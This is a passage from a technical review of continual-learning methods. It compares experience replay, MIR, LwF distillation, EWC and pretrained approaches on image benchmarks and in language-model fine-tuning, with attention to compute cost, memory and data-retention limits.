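Methods that adapt a pretrained network were the most accurate for the memory they used. RanPAC, which freezes the network and adds a layer of random projections, reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB. On TinyImageNet, raising its memory from 16 MB to 439 MB improved accuracy by only 1.2 points. These memory figures exclude the pretrained network, which is much larger than 16 MB.

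### Computation per training step

Let a forward pass, which computes the model's output for one example, cost 1 unit. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, costs about 2, so training on one example costs 3. With ten new images per step, and ten replayed images where the method uses them, the costs are:

| | Work in one step | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train on 10 images | 30 |
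| LwF | Train on 10, run the teacher on 10 | 40 |
| ER | Train on 20 | 60 |
| ER+LwF | Train on 20, run the teacher on 20 | 80 |
| MIR | Virtual update on 10 (30), two losses for each of 50 candidates (100), train on 20 (60) | 190 |

Scoring candidates takes over half of MIR's computation. An implementation could save 30 units by reusing the new batch's gradient from the virtual step in the real step, since both start from the same weights. In networks with batch normalisation, the result would be inexact because each image's gradient depends on the other images in the batch.

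EWC's penalty adds only a few operations per weight at each training step. Most of its extra computation comes after each task, when it estimates how important each weight is. For each image, the exact calculation needs one forward pass and one backward pass per class. If a forward pass counts as 1 unit and a backward pass as 2, the calculation takes 500 × (1 + 20) = 10,500 units for 500 images and ten classes. A single training pass over the 5,000 images of such a task takes 15,000 units. The estimate therefore adds little to the total computation if the model makes many passes over the data, but a lot if it makes only one.

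Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, measured the arithmetic operations of several methods relative to ER. They put LwF at 4/3 of ER's operations and MIR at 5/2. Every method in their tests also replays stored images, so their LwF is ER+LwF, whose ratio in the table is also 4/3 (80/60). Their figure for MIR is lower than the table's 190/60, or about 3.2.

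The number of candidates could account for the difference. With $n$ new images, $n$ replayed images and $C$ candidates, MIR costs

$$\frac{3n + 2C + 6n}{6n} = 1.5 + \frac{C}{3n}$$

times as much as ER. A charge of 5/2 corresponds to three candidates per new image, whereas Aljundi and colleagues used five in 2019. With 50 candidates and batches of 128 new images, MIR would cost only 1.6 times as much as ER. No single figure for MIR's cost applies to every experiment.

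### Plain replay with the same computation

An expensive method may beat ER simply because it does more work. To check this, Ghunaim and colleagues gave ER extra gradient steps on each batch until it used as much computation as its competitor. They scored the model on each new batch just before it trained on that batch, which they call online accuracy. RWalk here is the weight penalty from the 2018 paper *Riemannian Walk*. The results, in per cent, were:

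| | CIFAR-10, method | CIFAR-10, ER with equal computation | CIFAR-100, method | CIFAR-100, ER with equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF (with replay) | 52.48 | 54.09 | 15.14 | 14.79 |
| RWalk (with replay) | 51.17 | 56.71 | 14.56 | 16.35 |
| MIR | 53.15 | 58.03 | 17.73 | 17.37 |

ER beat MIR by 4.9 points on CIFAR-10, and MIR led by only 0.36 points on CIFAR-100. But the images in both datasets arrived in random order with no separate tasks, so all classes kept appearing throughout the stream and there was little forgetting for MIR to prevent. The buffer also held only 100 images, which left MIR with few to choose from. The test shows how fast each method learned but is weak evidence about forgetting.

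The 2019 MIR experiments on Split CIFAR-10 give a better comparison on real tasks, although they weren't designed to match computation. ER with five steps per batch used 300 units of computation and still scored below MIR with one step, which used 190. Increasing MIR to five steps raised its accuracy only from 47.6% to 49.3%, and would use 950 units if MIR repeated its search at each step.

### Streams that do not wait

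In many applications, new data keep arriving while the model is still training. Ghunaim and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with CLOC, a set of 39 million photos in order of time, where the model has to guess which of 712 regions each photo comes from. ER was just fast enough to train on every batch. A method that cost twice as much could train on only every second batch, and had to label the photos in between with an outdated model. With 40,000 stored photos, the online accuracies were:

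| | Cost relative to ER | Online accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 1 | 20.3 |
| ER-ACE | 1 | 19.4 |
| LwF (with replay) | 4/3 | 18.7 |
| RWalk (with replay) | 2 | 16.1 |
| MIR | 5/2 | 11.9 |
| GSS | 6 | 9.1 |

The order was the same with 10,000 and 20,000 stored photos. ER still came first when the researchers slowed it down so that it trained on as few batches as each competitor but took extra steps on them.

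Delay explains only part of MIR's low score. PoLRS, which trains three copies of the model with different learning rates, needs more computation than MIR but reached 13.6%. MIR also did worse than ordinary ER when the stream waited for it to finish. MIR was probably at a disadvantage because online accuracy depends on predicting the next photos, which tend to resemble recent ones. On held-out photos from earlier in a slow stream, MIR scored 0.7 points higher than ER, so it retained slightly more of what it had learned.

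### When storage is cheap and computation is not

Storage often costs far less than training. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) estimated that storing CLEAR, a large image benchmark, in the cloud cost at most 6 cents a month. One training run on it cost about $100. They therefore let every method store all past images but limited the number of training steps, so the model could revisit only part of the data at each stage.

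Under this limit, simple random replay did at least as well as every other method the researchers tried. Choosing varied images by clustering used up half the budget and gave clearly lower accuracy. The researchers did not test MIR because they judged it unsuitable for datasets of this size.

Distillation came close to replay alone in some tests. When new classes arrived in groups from a combined set of 2,000 ImageNet classes, the best distillation method averaged 64.0%, compared with 64.9% for replay alone. The gap was much wider on landmark photos in order of upload, with 26.4% for distillation and 35.7% for replay alone. It narrowed as the budget grew, from 11.4 points at the end of training with 40 steps per stage to 3.9 points with 400. This suggests that distillation did worse mainly because it had too few training steps.

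Prabhu and colleagues also counted compute in a way that somewhat disadvantaged distillation. They gave it two thirds as many steps as plain replay, which is correct if a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass. If it takes twice as much, distillation should have had three quarters as many. The extra steps would probably not have closed the 9-point gap.

More recent studies suggest that extra replay and careful sample selection both bring diminishing returns. In *Forget Forgetting* (2025), fine-tuning a language model on eight tasks took about 137 minutes and gave an average score of 0.35. Replay with the smallest memory took about 315 minutes and scored 0.33. Doubling the memory raised the score to 0.40, but doubling it again increased the time to about 450 minutes and lowered the score to 0.38. *Learning on the Fly* (2026) tested object detection for indoor drones and found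 that MIR stayed closer to joint training than ER did when the buffer held 5% or 10% of the data. At 25% to 50%, the replay methods performed about equally well, so MIR's extra computation brought little benefit.

How a fixed number of replay steps is spread over old tasks matters too. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* trained a language model on five subjects in turn. One version shared seven replay steps per stage among all earlier subjects. Logic received 16 replay steps in total but safety, a later subject, received only one. A second version gave every earlier subject seven steps at each stage:

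| | Replay or recovery steps | Total steps | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, seven steps shared | 28 | 132 | 48.3 |
| No replay, then a recovery stage at the end | 35 | 139 | 49.9 |
| Replay, seven steps per earlier subject | 70 | 174 | 50.6 |

The recovery stage retrained the model using copies of it saved after each subject. This came within 0.7 points of the most compute-intensive version with half as many extra steps. But the model would remain impaired until that final stage, and the saved copies take up far more space than text examples.

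### Privacy and retention rules

Some organisations are not allowed to keep old data, however cheap storage is. A hospital that has to delete patients' scans after a fixed period can't keep any of them in a replay buffer beyond that period. It could not lawfully adopt Prabhu and colleagues' setting, in which a system keeps everything it has seen. Moser and colleagues also note that replay's accuracy depends on raw data that privacy or retention rules may make unavailable.

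Compressing the buffer doesn't protect privacy if a decoder can reconstruct a recognisable scan from the stored values. Li and colleagues describe stored features as a better fit for privacy rules because the features contain no original pixels, though they also lose detail that could help the model.

Neither LwF nor EWC stores old examples, but EWC must estimate each weight's importance to the old task before the old data is deleted. LwF can start from any trained model, even if its training data no longer exists.

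Deleting the data doesn't guarantee privacy either. In 2022, Haim and colleagues reconstructed training images from the weights of trained classifiers, so a teacher or a set of old weights might also reveal information about patients. Deleting a scan from a buffer at the patient's request is simple, but the network's weights will still reflect it.

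## Head-to-head tests on image benchmarks

The most direct comparison of MIR and LwF is by Mai and colleagues (2021). They ran both methods on the same data streams, using the same small version of ResNet-18 with random starting weights. Each step used ten new images, and the replay methods added ten stored ones. Each image appeared in the stream once. The network had one output layer for all classes and did not receive the task number, so the researchers used LwF.MC, the class-incremental version of LwF. They used no data augmentation and averaged results over 15 runs on Split CIFAR-100 and Split MiniImageNet, and 10 on CORe50.

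### One pass with new classes

The final accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | Stored images | Split CIFAR-100 | Split MiniImageNet | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| LwF | 0 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| ER | 1,000 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 23.5 |
| MIR | 1,000 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 27.0 |
| iCaRL | 1,000 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 22.1 |
| GDumb | 1,000 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| ER | 5,000 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 27.5 |
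| MIR | 5,000 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 32.9 |
| iCaRL | 5,000 | 19.2 | 17.5 | 25.1 |
| GDumb | 5,000 | 22.1 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| ER | 10,000 | 18.4 | 15.9 | 28.2 |
| MIR | 10,000 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| iCaRL | 10,000 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| GDumb | 10,000 | 28.8 | 31.0 | 32.6 |
| Joint training, 70 passes | all | 49.7 | 51.9 | 51.7 |

With 1,000 stored images, MIR had little or no advantage over LwF on the first two datasets, although LwF stored nothing. LwF was 0.4 points behind on Split CIFAR-100 and 1.2 points ahead on Split MiniImageNet. A buffer of this size holds only about ten images per class by the end, too few to offset recency bias. (ER and MIR have identical averages and margins at this size on both datasets, 7.6 ± 0.5 and 6.4 ± 0.9. That would be a strange coincidence, so one row may be a copying error.)

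LwF's scores on these two datasets are low, but they exceed 5%, the most a model could score by recognising only the last five classes, so LwF did retain something. On CORe50 the equivalent maximum is 11%, because the last of nine tasks makes up a ninth of the average. LwF scored 7.1%, below this maximum and slightly below fine-tuning, so this result is no evidence that it retained anything.

Mai and colleagues relate LwF's failure on CORe50 to an earlier finding that distillation is more useful on small datasets. Task length probably matters too, because more training steps give the network longer to drift from what it learned before. After the first task, each CORe50 task has about 12,000 images, or 1,200 training steps, compared with 250 steps per task on Split CIFAR-100.

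The study may also understate what LwF can do, because the researchers tuned its learning rate on the first two tasks but set the weight of its distillation loss by a formula. According to their appendix, this weight equals the share of new classes, so in the last Split CIFAR-100 task distillation gets 0.05 and the labels get 0.95. This would weaken the protection of old classes as their number grows. The formula may be a misprint, since it is the reverse of the one the same paper used to add distillation to replay. The reverse weighting would also better fit the paper's explanation for LwF's low forgetting, which is that distillation held back new learning. Whichever formula the researchers used, a tuned weight might have given LwF a higher score.

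MIR's lead over ER was about 1 point on Split CIFAR-100, which is within the margins of error. The lead was 5.1 points on Split MiniImageNet with 10,000 stored images, and between 3.5 and 6.3 points on CORe50. MIR did better than every other method in the table on CORe50 at every buffer size.

iCaRL, which combines replay with distillation, had more than twice MIR's accuracy on the first two datasets with 1,000 images. Much of this lead probably comes from its classifier, which compares each test image with the average features of each class. When the researchers gave ER the same kind of classifier, its accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 rose from 7.6% to 14.6%, close to iCaRL's 16.7%. GDumb, the control that trains only on the buffer, won by a wide margin on those datasets with 10,000 images. That buffer holds a fifth of their training images but only about 8% of CORe50's, where MIR stayed ahead.

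### One pass with the same classes

Mai and colleagues also tested the methods on streams where no new classes appear. They made three of these from MiniImageNet, each with ten tasks that contain all 100 classes. From one task to the next, the images become noisier, more blurred or more covered by an obstruction. The fourth stream is the version of CORe50 with fixed objects and changing conditions. The final accuracies, in per cent, were:

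| | Stored images | Noise | Occlusion | Blur | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 2.4 | 14.0 |
| LwF | 0 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 11.1 |
| ER | 1,000 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 5.3 | 24.1 |
| MIR | 1,000 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 5.5 | 26.5 |
| ER | 5,000 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 8.6 | 28.3 |
| MIR | 5,000 | 22.5 | 22.0 | 8.1 | 34.0 |
| ER | 10,000 | 24.3 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 30.0 |
| MIR | 10,000 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 9.6 | 33.3 |
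| Joint training | all | 37.3 | 38.6 | 11.9 | 51.7 |

LwF fell below fine-tuning on three of the four streams. The researchers conclude only that distillation may not be useful in this setting. A likely reason is that the label loss and the distillation loss act on the same classes. For example, if an old model trained on clear photos gives a noisy photo of a dog only a 30% chance of being a dog, distillation pulls the new model's score towards 30% while the label pulls it towards 100%. The two losses conflict less when every task has new classes, because the old model was not trained on them.

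Replay was well ahead of LwF on all four streams, even with only 1,000 stored images. A small buffer helps more here than it did in the class-incremental tests because recency bias in favour of new classes can't arise. Choosing the images with MIR made little difference on the MiniImageNet streams, where MIR was always within two points of ER, but on CORe50 MIR led by 2.4 to 5.7 points.

MIR therefore had an advantage on CORe50 both with and without new classes, which suggests that the cause is the dataset rather than class imbalance. Task length may again be the reason. Each task in this version has about 15,000 images, three times as many as in the MiniImageNet streams, so more interference can build up for MIR to prevent.

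GDumb scored between 9.6% and 11.5% on this version of CORe50, whatever the size of its buffer. Mai and colleagues' pseudocode implies that the buffer held mostly images from the earliest tasks, although they suggest it held mostly images from the latest ones. In the pseudocode, GDumb stores a new image only while that image's class has fewer than its share of slots. With 10,000 slots and 50 classes, each class has 200 slots, which fill up during the first task. The buffer then stops changing, so GDumb trains only on images from the earliest conditions.

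### How easily MIR's lead disappears

The 2021 study also tested simple additions to ER and MIR. With 10,000 stored images, the class-incremental accuracies in per cent were:

| | Split CIFAR-100, ER | Split CIFAR-100, MIR | Split MiniImageNet, ER | Split MiniImageNet, MIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 18.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Loss limited to the classes in the batch | 20.4 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 23.0 |
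| Five training steps per batch | 26.4 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 22.0 |
| Classifier based on average features | 31.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 28.6 |
| Extra training on the buffer after each task | 32.0 | 35.2 | 36.3 | 37.3 |

Every addition improved ER more than switching to MIR did, and some also removed MIR's lead. On Split MiniImageNet, MIR was 5.1 points ahead of ER with one step per batch but 2.1 points behind with five.

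Extra training on the buffer, at a tenth of the usual learning rate, gave the best results for both methods. With this training, MIR still led by 3.2 points on Split CIFAR-100, but ER led by 5.3. Unlike MIR itself, the extra training requires knowing when a task ends. With only 1,000 stored images, it worked less well for MIR (9.7% on Split CIFAR-100) than for ER (12.0%).

### The 2023 comparison

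Mai and colleagues tried 28 combinations of settings for ER and 24 for MIR. In 2023, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tuned all their methods much more thoroughly, running 200 trials for each method on the first four of 20 tasks. They also took three training steps per batch on Split CIFAR-100 and nine on TinyImageNet, and applied random crops and flips to all training images.

Their study included ER+LwF, which adds LwF's distillation loss to replay, but not LwF alone. These are final accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs:

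| | Split CIFAR-100, 500 stored images | Split CIFAR-100, 2,000 | Split CIFAR-100, 8,000 | TinyImageNet, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 15.7 ± 1.2 | 28.2 ± 1.2 | 34.9 ± 1.8 | 21.2 ± 0.6 |
| MIR | 15.7 ± 1.4 | 29.4 ± 1.9 | 31.8 ± 1.4 | 21.3 ± 0.8 |
| ER+LwF | 19.7 ± 1.5 | 30.4 ± 0.8 | 36.7 ± 1.3 | 22.7 ± 1.1 |
| ER-ACE | 20.8 ± 0.9 | 29.9 ± 0.6 | 35.1 ± 1.2 | 23.6 ± 0.7 |
| GDumb | 8.8 ± 0.5 | 18.5 ± 0.5 | 39.6 ± 0.4 | 13.1 ± 0.4 |
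| ER on a shuffled stream | 28.3 ± 1.5 | 35.3 ± 1.5 | 39.0 ± 1.8 | 26.5 ± 0.6 |

ER with 2,000 stored images reached 28.2% here, while Mai and colleagues measured 17.0% with 5,000. Better training therefore mattered much more than the choice between ER and MIR.

ER+LwF had a higher average than ER and MIR in all four tests, and its lead was largest with the smallest buffer. With a buffer of 2,000 images, MIR's average was between those of ER and ER+LwF, and its spread overlapped both of theirs. MIR was no better than ER with 500 images or on TinyImageNet. With 8,000 images, it was 3.1 points worse than ER, a gap that chance would not easily produce.

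MIR also did worse during training. With 2,000 stored images, its accuracy averaged over the whole stream was 33.1%, compared with 36.6% for ER and 39.2% for ER+LwF. Its accuracy started low and caught up later. MIR also did not learn better features than ER. After the researchers trained new output layers on all the data, MIR reached 43.4% and ER 44.9%.

Part of MIR's weaker performance may come from implementation details. The researchers passed new and replayed images through the network together for ER but separately for MIR, because each method worked better that way. This affects batch normalisation. MIR's implementation also updated the normalisation averages while scoring its candidates, which ER never does. (The paper describes MIR as selecting the images whose loss decreases most, presumably a slip for "increases".)

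#### The number of replayed images

The size of the replay batch affected accuracy more than any choice between these methods. With 8,000 stored images, replaying 118 images per step instead of ten raised ER's accuracy from 34.9% to 43.0%. This nearly matched the 43.5% of supervised contrastive replay (SCR), a more elaborate method that already replayed that many. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that SCR probably scored high with this buffer because of its large replay batch.

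The larger batch takes more computation, since each step trains on 128 images instead of 20. The result is still a reason for caution about comparisons that leave the batch size at ten for every method. The researchers had wanted to tune the batch size, but a large batch always did best in trials on the first four tasks. With so few tasks, the buffer covers the old data well, and training mostly on the buffer is close to the best strategy. They therefore fixed the size at ten for all methods except SCR.

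### What remains of the 2019 result

In 2019, maximally interfered retrieval (MIR) beat experience replay (ER) by more than 6 points on Split CIFAR-10 with 50 or 100 stored images per class. In the later studies, MIR led by that much only on CORe50, though it came close on Split MiniImageNet with the largest buffer. On Split CIFAR-100, it led by about 1 point in 2021, and its 2023 results ranged from 1.2 points ahead of ER to 3.1 points behind.

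The 2023 tests used more steps per batch than the earlier ones, as well as random changes to the images, more tuning and a different treatment of batch normalisation. The extra steps are a plausible cause of the different results, because they removed MIR's lead on Split MiniImageNet in 2021. But on Split CIFAR-10 in 2019, MIR kept its lead with five steps.

The number of classes could also matter. A replay batch of ten images can cover all eight old classes at the end of Split CIFAR-10 but at most ten of the 95 on Split CIFAR-100, and MIR tends to concentrate on a few classes. This can't be the whole explanation either, since Jin and colleagues found a lead of only 1.1 points on Split CIFAR-10 in 2020. None of these studies changed one factor at a time across datasets, so the cause remains unclear.

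When a replay buffer is already in place and task boundaries are known, the 2023 results favour adding distillation rather than MIR. MIR is easier to justify on streams with long tasks, where it outperformed ER more consistently. Unlike ER+LwF, it also works without task boundaries.

### Many passes over each task

Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, tested 13 methods with many passes over each task. They left out methods designed for the online setting, including MIR. Their main benchmark was CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, with a ResNet-32 trained from scratch. They chose each method's settings task by task without looking ahead at later data. The average accuracies after the tenth task, in per cent, were:

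| | Task number given, no stored images | Task number not given, no stored images | Task number not given, 2,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 10.1 | 37.9 |
| LwF | 76.6 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Learning without Memorizing | 70.4 | 21.9 | 37.4 |
| EWC | 56.7 | 13.1 | 28.1 |
| SI | 53.1 | 13.6 | 18.5 |
| MAS | 58.6 | 13.9 | 18.9 |

Among the methods that store no images, LwF was the best in both settings. It beat the weight penalties by at least 18 points when the model received the task number and by at least 16 points when it did not. Its 30.2% is far above the 7.2% it reached in one pass in 2021, but that test had twenty tasks, a different network and a different version of the loss.

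LwF also beat Learning without Memorizing, which adds a loss on the regions of the image that the network relies on. Dhar and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2018 when they compared their method with LwF.MC, so much of the gain they measured may depend on which version of LwF is the baseline.

Storing images reversed the ranking of LwF and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with 2,000 stored images, which amounts to plain replay, gained almost 28 points, while LwF gained less than one. Adding LwF's distillation loss to replay thus reduced accuracy by 7.1 points. This reduction grew with the number of tasks, from 2.3 points after two tasks to 5.5 after five.

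This conflicts with the 2023 online tests, where the same combination helped. One possible reason is that the distillation loss was weighted too heavily, which also made replay worse in the 2021 online tests when the buffer was large. Another is that distillation passes on the old model's mistakes, including its recency bias. BiC and End-to-End, which combine replay and distillation but then correct the output layer, reached 42.9% and 42.1% on the same benchmark. Distillation therefore seems to work well with replay in multi-pass training if something else corrects the bias.

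Masana and colleagues found that on larger datasets, EWC combined better with replay of stored images than LwF did. This held for the faces of 1,000 people and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, each split into 25 tasks. On ImageNet, replay alone also did better than replay with LwF. When the tasks came from six very different datasets, such as flowers, cars and human actions, no method clearly beat plain replay with five images per class.

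The ranking of methods can also change with the network. On 100 ImageNet classes, BiC performed best on three networks with shortcut connections, including ResNet-18, while iCaRL performed best on two older designs without them.

#### Storing difficult images

Masana and colleagues also tested ways to choose which images to store, whereas MIR chooses which stored images to replay. With plain replay, accuracy after ten tasks was 37.1% when the stored images were chosen at random and 36.5% when iCaRL's herding rule chose the most typical ones. It was 21.8% when the stored images were the ones the model was least certain about, and 20.4% when they were the ones closest to the boundary between classes.

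A buffer that ends with 20 images per class represents those classes badly if the images are unusual. MIR fills its buffer at random, so it searches for harmed images within a representative set.

### Recent tests under common conditions

In December 2025, Li and colleagues released LibContinual, a software library that trains and tests 19 methods with the same procedure. For most methods, their results were within 2 points of the originally published ones. The library includes LwF, EWC, iCaRL and ER-ACE but neither MIR nor plain ER, so it doesn't compare MIR with LwF. The August 2026 study by Hess and colleagues doesn't either, because it tests LwF only against random replay.

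Li and colleagues tested the methods with a single pass over the data, in batches of ten. The last two rows are methods that adapt a pretrained network. The final accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| LwF | 26.6 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| iCaRL | 42.8 | 16.2 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| ER-ACE | 48.4 | 24.7 | 20.6 | 7.4 |
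| L2P, pretrained | 87.6 | 79.1 | 82.5 | 62.8 |
| RanPAC, pretrained | 94.4 | 88.1 | 84.1 | 69.7 |

The first four methods ranked in the same order on all four datasets. From best to worst, they were ER-ACE, iCaRL, LwF and EWC. Storage was not equal, since only the two replay methods, ER-ACE and iCaRL, kept images. On every dataset except CIFAR-10, ER-ACE's lead over iCaRL was larger than iCaRL's lead over LwF.

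#### Tasks from different datasets

Another LibContinual experiment shows how much LwF depends on the similarity of old and new images. Li and colleagues used five datasets: CIFAR-10, two of digits, one of letters and one of clothing. In one version, each task was a whole dataset. In the other, they shuffled the classes of all five, so a task might contain dogs, aeroplanes and the digit 7.

LwF's final accuracy was 39.8% with separate datasets and 54.9% with mixed ones. The researchers suggest that its constraint keeps the model from specialising in patterns specific to one task. A simpler explanation is that each mixed task contains images from the same sources as earlier tasks, so the distillation loss preserves the old outputs on images much more like the old ones. EWC, which doesn't use new images to protect old knowledge, gained only 2.5 points from mixing.

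The replay methods' scores depended much less on how the tasks were composed. iCaRL scored 81.2% with separate datasets and 81.8% with mixed ones, and ER-ACE scored 85.9% and 82.7%, respectively. Replay stores images from the old datasets in either case, so it does not need the new task's images to resemble the old ones.

#### How many stored images LwF is worth

The 2026 study by Hess and colleagues allows a rough comparison of LwF and replay in the case that suits LwF best, where every part of the data has the same classes and the same kinds of images. In their ImageNet test, LwF scored 79.9%, between replay with 1,250 stored images from each earlier part (79.4%) and replay with 6,250 (80.6%). By the last part, these buffers held about 3% and 15% of the whole dataset.

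Distillation did even better when the network learned features without labels. CaSSLe, a version of distillation for this kind of training, reached 72.1%. Replay needed 12,500 images from each earlier part to beat it, reaching 72.6%. With 6,250 images, replay reached 71.6%. In both kinds of training, all methods ran for the same total number of steps, so replay with a larger buffer did not get extra training.

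These figures do not reflect recency bias, because they come from new output layers trained on all the data. They also do not measure how well LwF would choose between old and new classes in normal use, where the earlier tests found its largest weakness.

Hess and colleagues argue that learning from all the data at once has a benefit, which they call co-observation, that is separate from preventing forgetting. In their example with handwritten digits, a network first learned to tell odd from even on clean images, then small from large on noisy ones. The test was to tell odd from even on noisy images, which requires what was learned from both tasks. Features learned from the two tasks together did better than the combined features of models saved after each task, even though the saved models could not forget.

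The same reasoning should apply strongly to classes that a model never trains on together. If a model learns birds in one task and ships in another, neither task trains it to learn features that separate the two. This study did not test this case because all its ImageNet parts contained the same classes. For class-incremental learning, it relies on earlier papers, including the 2021 work by Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues on features that distinguish classes from different tasks.

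### Starting from a pretrained network

The largest differences in the LibContinual tests come from pretraining. On CIFAR-100, L2P and RanPAC scored over 50 points more than ER-ACE, the best of the four methods trained from scratch. Both pretrained methods keep the main network frozen, which leaves much less to forget, and neither stores old images. L2P learns a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, that adjust the network's behaviour.

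The methods started from different networks, so results like these don't show that prompts are better than replay or distillation. A fair test would give every method the same pretrained network. Moser and colleagues did this in their 2026 experiments with fine-tuning, EWC and LwF on CIFAR-100. All three finished within 1.3 points of each other, with LwF last, so starting from good features made LwF's protection almost irrelevant in that test.

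High scores may also partly reflect pretraining. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a common source of pretraining data, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on classes treated as new in the sequence.

RanPAC and L2P did worse when tasks mixed unrelated classes. In the experiment with five datasets, RanPAC fell from 87.1% with separate datasets to 58.0% with mixed ones, and L2P fell from 64.7% to 47.6%. With mixed datasets, both scored well below iCaRL and ER-ACE. Li and colleagues think methods like RanPAC and L2P rely on the classes within a task having something in common.

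A large first task has a similar effect to pretraining. When Masana and colleagues put 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes in the first task, nearly all methods that used stored images improved. The gain was especially noticeable for a simple baseline that froze its features after that task. EWC with replay also did much better than with ten equal tasks.

Hess and colleagues did not test pretrained models, but they expect forgetting to matter more than co-observation (seeing old and new data together) when training changes a pretrained network only slightly. They expect co-observation to matter more when further training substantially changes the network's features.

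## Replay and distillation in language models

In the image studies, the researchers always had the old images, even when a method was not allowed to store them. People who fine-tune language models rarely have the old data, because pretraining text is vast and most developers do not release it. The text also doesn't divide neatly into tasks. A model learns grammar, facts, arithmetic and code from the same web pages, so researchers can test only a sample of what it might forget. But unlike an image classifier, a language model can generate examples that resemble its own training data.

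### The old model as generator and teacher

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use this ability to replace the missing data. They freeze a copy of the model before training on new data, generate text with the copy, and penalise the model when its predictions on that text move away from the copy's. Write $\pi$ for the frozen copy, $p_\theta$ for the model in training, and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$ in a generated text $x$. The loss is

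$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big).$$

A simpler option is to train on the generated text in the usual way, by predicting each next token. On average, this gives the same gradient. For whole texts, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[\log \pi(x)] - \mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

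The first term does not depend on $\theta$, and the second, including its minus sign, is the ordinary next-token loss on text from the frozen copy.

The two options differ in how noisy their gradients are. Suppose the copy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model still assigns the same probabilities. The KL penalty then has a gradient of zero. Next-token training uses only the token the copy sampled, so its gradient for the three scores is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) if that was the first token and (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) if it was the second. These gradients average to zero over many samples, but each one moves the weights even though the model has forgotten nothing.

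The KL penalty is LwF's distillation loss, applied to generated text instead of new-task inputs. The frozen language model both generates the text and serves as the teacher. Unlike LwF, this method can therefore distil on text that resembles the old data, and it needs neither a separate generator nor a stored copy of that data.

Marek and colleagues first tried this on a tiny model with 2 million weights, which learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but did not fall when training included generated examples of those tasks.

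They then pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but became worse at predicting web text. The KL penalty caused the least forgetting, and generated text worked as well as real pretraining text. Next-token training on replayed text caused slightly more forgetting. With LoRA, which freezes the model and trains only small added matrices, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than with full fine-tuning.

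The largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model already trained to answer users' requests. Given only the marker for the beginning of a text, it still wrote documents like those in pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical paper or a Python script. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's training data is not public, so they compared generated text with text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3.

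The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because it taught the model to imitate another source of text, while the KL penalty only discouraged changes in its predictions. Substitute data can therefore be safe for distillation even when using it for plain replay is harmful.

#### When the model is full

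Replay cannot prevent forgetting if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that current language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights can hold 1.5 to 3 MB.

They pretrained two models of this size on English and then fine-tuned both on Spanish with the KL penalty. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models never reached the target for Spanish.

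This matters because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, though replay reduced forgetting more than size did.

A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the number of training steps grew in inverse proportion to the rate. Replay let the researchers use a high learning rate and finish training much sooner with little forgetting. Apart from the Llama test, nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights, and most added only one new task.

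### Which outputs to protect

Fine-tuning can damage how a model answers more than what it knows. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, taught three models with 3 to 4 billion weights new facts from technical documents and recent biomedical articles. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning, the typical response to a test of instruction-following shrank from 190 words to 20. One model's accuracy on that test fell from 71% to 9% after training on the biomedical facts. Accuracy hardly changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that the researchers scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options.

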